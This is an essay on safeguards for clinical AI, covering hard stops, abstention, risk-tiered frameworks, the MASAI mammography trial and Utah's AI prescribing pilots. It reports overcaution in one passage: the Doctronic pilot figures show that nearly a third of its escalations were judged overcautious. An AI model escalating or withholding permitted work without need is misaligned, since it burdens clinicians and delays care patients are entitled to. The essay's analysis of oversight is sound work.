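Monitoring does not protect the first patients harmed, so the hospital needs to be able to act quickly. PAHO's *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), a checklist from the WHO's regional office for the Americas and the Inter-American Development Bank, requires institutions to suspend a high-impact system at once if it causes significant harm, discriminates between groups or escapes human control. They must also suspend it if its performance falls below a level they set in advance, and they must have a written plan for returning to manual work. The plan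 is easy to neglect, because staff who have relied on an alert for three years may no longer have a routine for finding sepsis without it.

### Labels and hard stops

Developers can state on a label what a system is for, whom they tested it on and where it performs badly. Labels can prevent a mismatch between system and patient, such as using an adult model on a child. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (Sezgin and Boch, 2026) cites a review in which only 19% of cleared paediatric AI devices had used training data from children. But a label cannot list weaknesses nobody has found, and it does not help with errors on the patients the system is meant for.

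There is little evidence that labels change what clinicians do. In the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, the warnings that helped physicians included the model's general record, which resembles a label, but they also included a rating of each recommendation. The trial does not show how much the general record contributed.

A more dependable approach is to build the limit into the software. If a program won't run for anyone under 18, doctors don't have to remember that its developers tested it only on adults. This works only when the limit depends on a recorded fact, such as age or pregnancy, and the record is correct.

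### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also show how uncertain it is, or pass doubtful cases to a person. This catches only errors made with low confidence. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray study, keeping only a network's most confident flags removed some false alarms but left many confident mistakes.

Results from routine care are similar. In Utah, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to recommend renewing prescriptions that a clinician wrote earlier. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system escalated 28% of cases in the first five months, and reviewers judged 31% of those escalations overcautious. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals and disagreed with the other 9%, none of which the system had escalated as doubtful.

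Some methods give a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, and adjust its size so that the right diagnosis is in the set for, say, 90% of patients. The 90% is an average, so the remaining 10% may mostly be people with unusual diseases. It also holds only if new patients resemble those used to set up the method. A set could also reassure doctors too much, as GPT-4's ranked lists of diagnoses seem to have done.

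### Clinicians who answer first

If a clinician records her opinion before she sees the system's, she can't unknowingly copy it, and any disagreement becomes visible. A German breast screening study of more than 460,000 women, published in January 2025, included a similar step. The software prompted a radiologist to look again if she had read a mammogram as clear but it had rated the image highly suspicious. It did this about 4,000 times, and doctors later diagnosed about 200 cancers in those women. The study was not randomised, and some radiologists might have corrected themselves without the prompt, but few other safeguards have been tried on this scale.

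Clinicians who give their own answer before seeing the AI's can still abandon a correct one. *Algorithmic Opacity* cites an experiment in which expert pathologists, working under time pressure, overturned their own correct assessments after seeing wrong AI advice. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' dermatology study, answering first made no significant difference to physicians' final accuracy. The method also cannot reveal a mistake that the clinician and the system both make.

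It also takes extra time, and it suits tasks in which a clinician would examine the patient anyway. It is of little use for an alert that monitors a whole ward, because clinicians can't commit to a judgement about patients they aren't looking at.

### Explaining the institution

In *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022), the philosophers Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning say they think both sides of the debate overlook what clinicians need to know. A post hoc explanation of one output does not show that the system is reliable, and an accuracy score means little to a doctor who doesn't know how it was measured or whether it applies to her ward. They argue that the institutions that design and deploy a system owe her an "institutional explanation" of why she should rely on it in her own work.

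For the sepsis alert, the hospital would tell its staff why it bought the system, which definition of sepsis the developers used, and why they set the threshold where they did. A lower threshold would have caught 90% of cases but produced twice as many false alarms. A doctor can reasonably ask who decided that the extra alarms were not worth it, and whether any clinicians took part. The hospital would also explain how it audits the alert and handles complaints about it.

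Much of this is transparency as defined earlier, but Theunissen and Browning also demand reasons. A vendor can publish a sensitivity of 80% without justifying the threshold behind it, and the choice of threshold affects patients more than most details in a feature attribution.

An institutional explanation does not show whether a particular alert is right. The organisations that provide it also have an interest in defending their purchase, so staff would need to see the audit results as well as the hospital's summary of them. A small hospital may know little about the system beyond what is in the vendor's brochure.

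### Schemes that tie safeguards to risk

The WHO matches information to the audience and documentation to the risk, but it does not set a level of explanation for any risk class. Three schemes from 2026 are more specific about what each kind of system needs.

| Scheme | Tiers | Explanation required | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* | Low: appointment scheduling, billing codes. Moderate: monitoring of chronic disease, priority for outpatient appointments. High: critical care, acute diagnosis, emergency triage | Low: minimal. Moderate: feature attributions such as SHAP or LIME. High: reasons in clinical terms, and cases that people can audit one by one | No, it is conceptual |
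| PAHO | Tier 1: drafting and office work. Tier 2: risk scores, decision support, triage assistance. Tier 3: diagnosis, eligibility, allocation of resources, national surveillance | None for single outputs in any tier | Only on three simulated cases |
| Sezgin and Boch | None, but seven areas to check | Whatever suits the audience and the use | No test reported |

The British framework goes furthest. It bases the risk level on how severe the harm could be, how much freedom the clinician keeps, whether the decision is reversible and how vulnerable the patients are. For high-risk systems, a "meaningful explanation" must include the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the error rates for patients with that presentation.

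Test data can supply the error rates, but the first two parts require an explanation that is faithful to the model. The paper warns that SHAP and LIME can be unstable, unfaithful and open to manipulation. It accepts them for moderate risk but names no method good enough for high risk. A hospital that took the framework literally might have to give up neural networks in emergency triage, even if the networks found more of the sickest patients. The paper sets no technical threshold that would settle the matter.

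The British authors mainly want to be able to account for harm afterwards, and there are simpler ways to help with that. A vendor could store the inputs, output and software version for every patient, and let investigators rerun the case with changed values. The paper calls for a legal duty on vendors to provide tools for such audits, which is easier to defend than its demand for reasons at the bedside.

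PAHO relies on evidence and control. Tier 3 systems fail, whatever their other scores, if they lack results for separate patient groups, independent validation, a way for people to override them, a senior owner or a monitoring plan. But elsewhere PAHO's document calls external validation only "strongly recommended" for the same tier.

In Tier 2, averaging the scores can hide weak evidence. PAHO gives the example of a triage tool at an invented hospital, which has no external validation. The tool scores 75 for governance, 75 for human control and 37.5 for evidence, so its readiness score is 62.5, just below the pass mark of 65. With 87.5 for governance, it would have passed on the same poor evidence. The tool also falls short on bias, so it receives only a temporary authorisation, with up to 90 days to meet the conditions. The British framework puts emergency triage in its highest tier, so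 the two schemes differ on how risky such a tool is as well as on what would make it safe.

Sezgin and Boch recommend telling families whether AI contributed to a recommendation, what the AI is for, how uncertain it is, how the hospital protects the child's data, and that the clinician is accountable and can overrule it. They think families usually do not need a technical account of the model, and that one may confuse them. The checklist also includes criteria for permanently retiring a system, which the other two schemes treat less fully.

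### A second reader for mammograms

The best evidence for a black box comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to a new method, in which the AI software Transpara sorted the mammograms first and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The software raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Because the extra cancers might have been harmless, the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's own standard for showing that the new method was no worse.

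Radiologists in that trial saw a score and marks on the image, and they could examine the marked tissue. Given the trial's results, an explanation of the score seems unlikely to add much for most women. Hospitals elsewhere would still have to check their own figures. In many American clinics only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the comparison with two Swedish radiologists does not apply directly. At Johns Hopkins, local testing showed that the "elevated" category meant much less for women who had had breast surgery or had a biopsy clip. A label or a separate threshold could now account for that difference.

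### A treatment that depends on the patient's values

The same safeguards protect patients much less when a program recommends treatments. In an invented example, a program compares surgery with regular monitoring for a man with early prostate cancer. It predicts that with surgery, his risk of the cancer spreading would fall from 9% to 5%, but his risk of lasting urinary leakage would rise from 9% to 25%.

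Surgery reduces the risk of spread by 4 points and increases the risk of leakage by 16. If only these two outcomes matter to him, surgery is the better choice when he considers spread more than four times as bad as leakage. Researchers can test all four predictions by following similar men, but they can't test the ranking in the same way, because two men with identical predictions could rightly choose differently. A confidence score next to the recommendation would be misleading for the same reason.

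The best protection here is to show the predictions separately, without a ranking. If the program ranks the options, the man could state his priorities before he sees the result. His doctor could then change the weight given to leakage and see whether the ranking reverses. Like the man offered chemotherapy in the earlier example, he needs to know what the program is designed to achieve.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

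On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions in Utah that no clinician writes. Patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the severity of the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes. Review by physicians loosens in three stages:

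1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions directly, and physicians review all of them afterwards, once a week.
3. After that, physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

Utah's safeguards include almost everything discussed above except explanation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software must block or escalate cases that are severe or involve minors or patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. It may not prescribe pills. Patients can reach a physician at any hour, and outside auditors examine the decision logs. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns every prescription to physician review.

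To advance, the software must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stop" (a patient it should have passed to a physician), according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's internal tests had already shown more than 96% agreement, so the company expected to pass. For a psychiatric refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set thresholds of 98% and then 99%.

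The first stage is too small to prove much. If physicians disagree with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If 20 of the 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the software caught all 20, it could still be missing up to about 14% of such patients. Physicians could also agree with a wrong prescription, and their agreement would be stronger evidence if they chose a treatment before seeing the software's choice.

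An overall agreement rate can hide a group for whom the software works badly. Redness, for example, is harder to see on dark skin. If physicians agreed with 437 of 450 prescriptions for patients with light skin and 38 of 50 for those with dark skin, overall agreement would be 95%, but agreement for those with dark skin would be only 76%. The state has corrected a similar weakness in the Doctronic pilot, which could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own.

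Random checks will probably find common faults but may miss rare ones for a while. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 5 of them with the same serious fault. A random 10% sample each month has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five in the first month and a 79% chance of including at least one faulty prescription within three months. The reviewer then has to recognise the fault. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins with patients. These may reveal some problems sooner, because the company passes patients who are not improving to a clinician.

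That may be acceptable for these medicines, since their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Evidence from the older pilot is limited but mildly reassuring. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic's renewals after about three months. However, it also had no robust evidence of benefit, and physicians were still authorising every request.

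Utah's medical licensing board objected to that pilot, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter to the state in April. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), cited agreement rates and escalation figures as the means of oversight. Those figures can show whether the system works overall, but a physician reading a single request can notice something about that patient that no one thought to measure. In the acne pilot, a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

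By the third stage, no clinician will read most of the prescriptions, so explanations no longer serve their usual purpose of helping a doctor decide whether to accept the advice. Each prescription still carries a physician's name. That physician can't justify choices she never saw, but she can answer for the rules, the list of medicines and the test results, so she needs information about those.

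The patient is the person most likely to read an explanation, but she is poorly equipped to judge it. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' study, wrong AI advice reduced laypeople's accuracy more when it came with an explanation. A list of the facts the app recorded would be safer for her than an argument. If the list shows moderate acne, no allergies and no pregnancy, she can correct a mistake without knowing any dermatology. The company can also tell her exactly why it turned her away, because the hard stops are written rules. A severity score based on photographs is much harder to explain.

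The pharmacist may be the only professional who handles every prescription. The record marks each one as AI-initiated, so she knows to be careful but not what to check. If she had the same short list of facts, she could compare the patient's answers with the pharmacy's records and call the company's physician about any conflict.

Explanation methods are most useful to state auditors and Nolla's engineers, who can look for patterns across thousands of photographs, such as a severity score that rises in poor lighting. If a patient is harmed, investigators will also need her photographs, her answers and the exact version of the software to run her case again.
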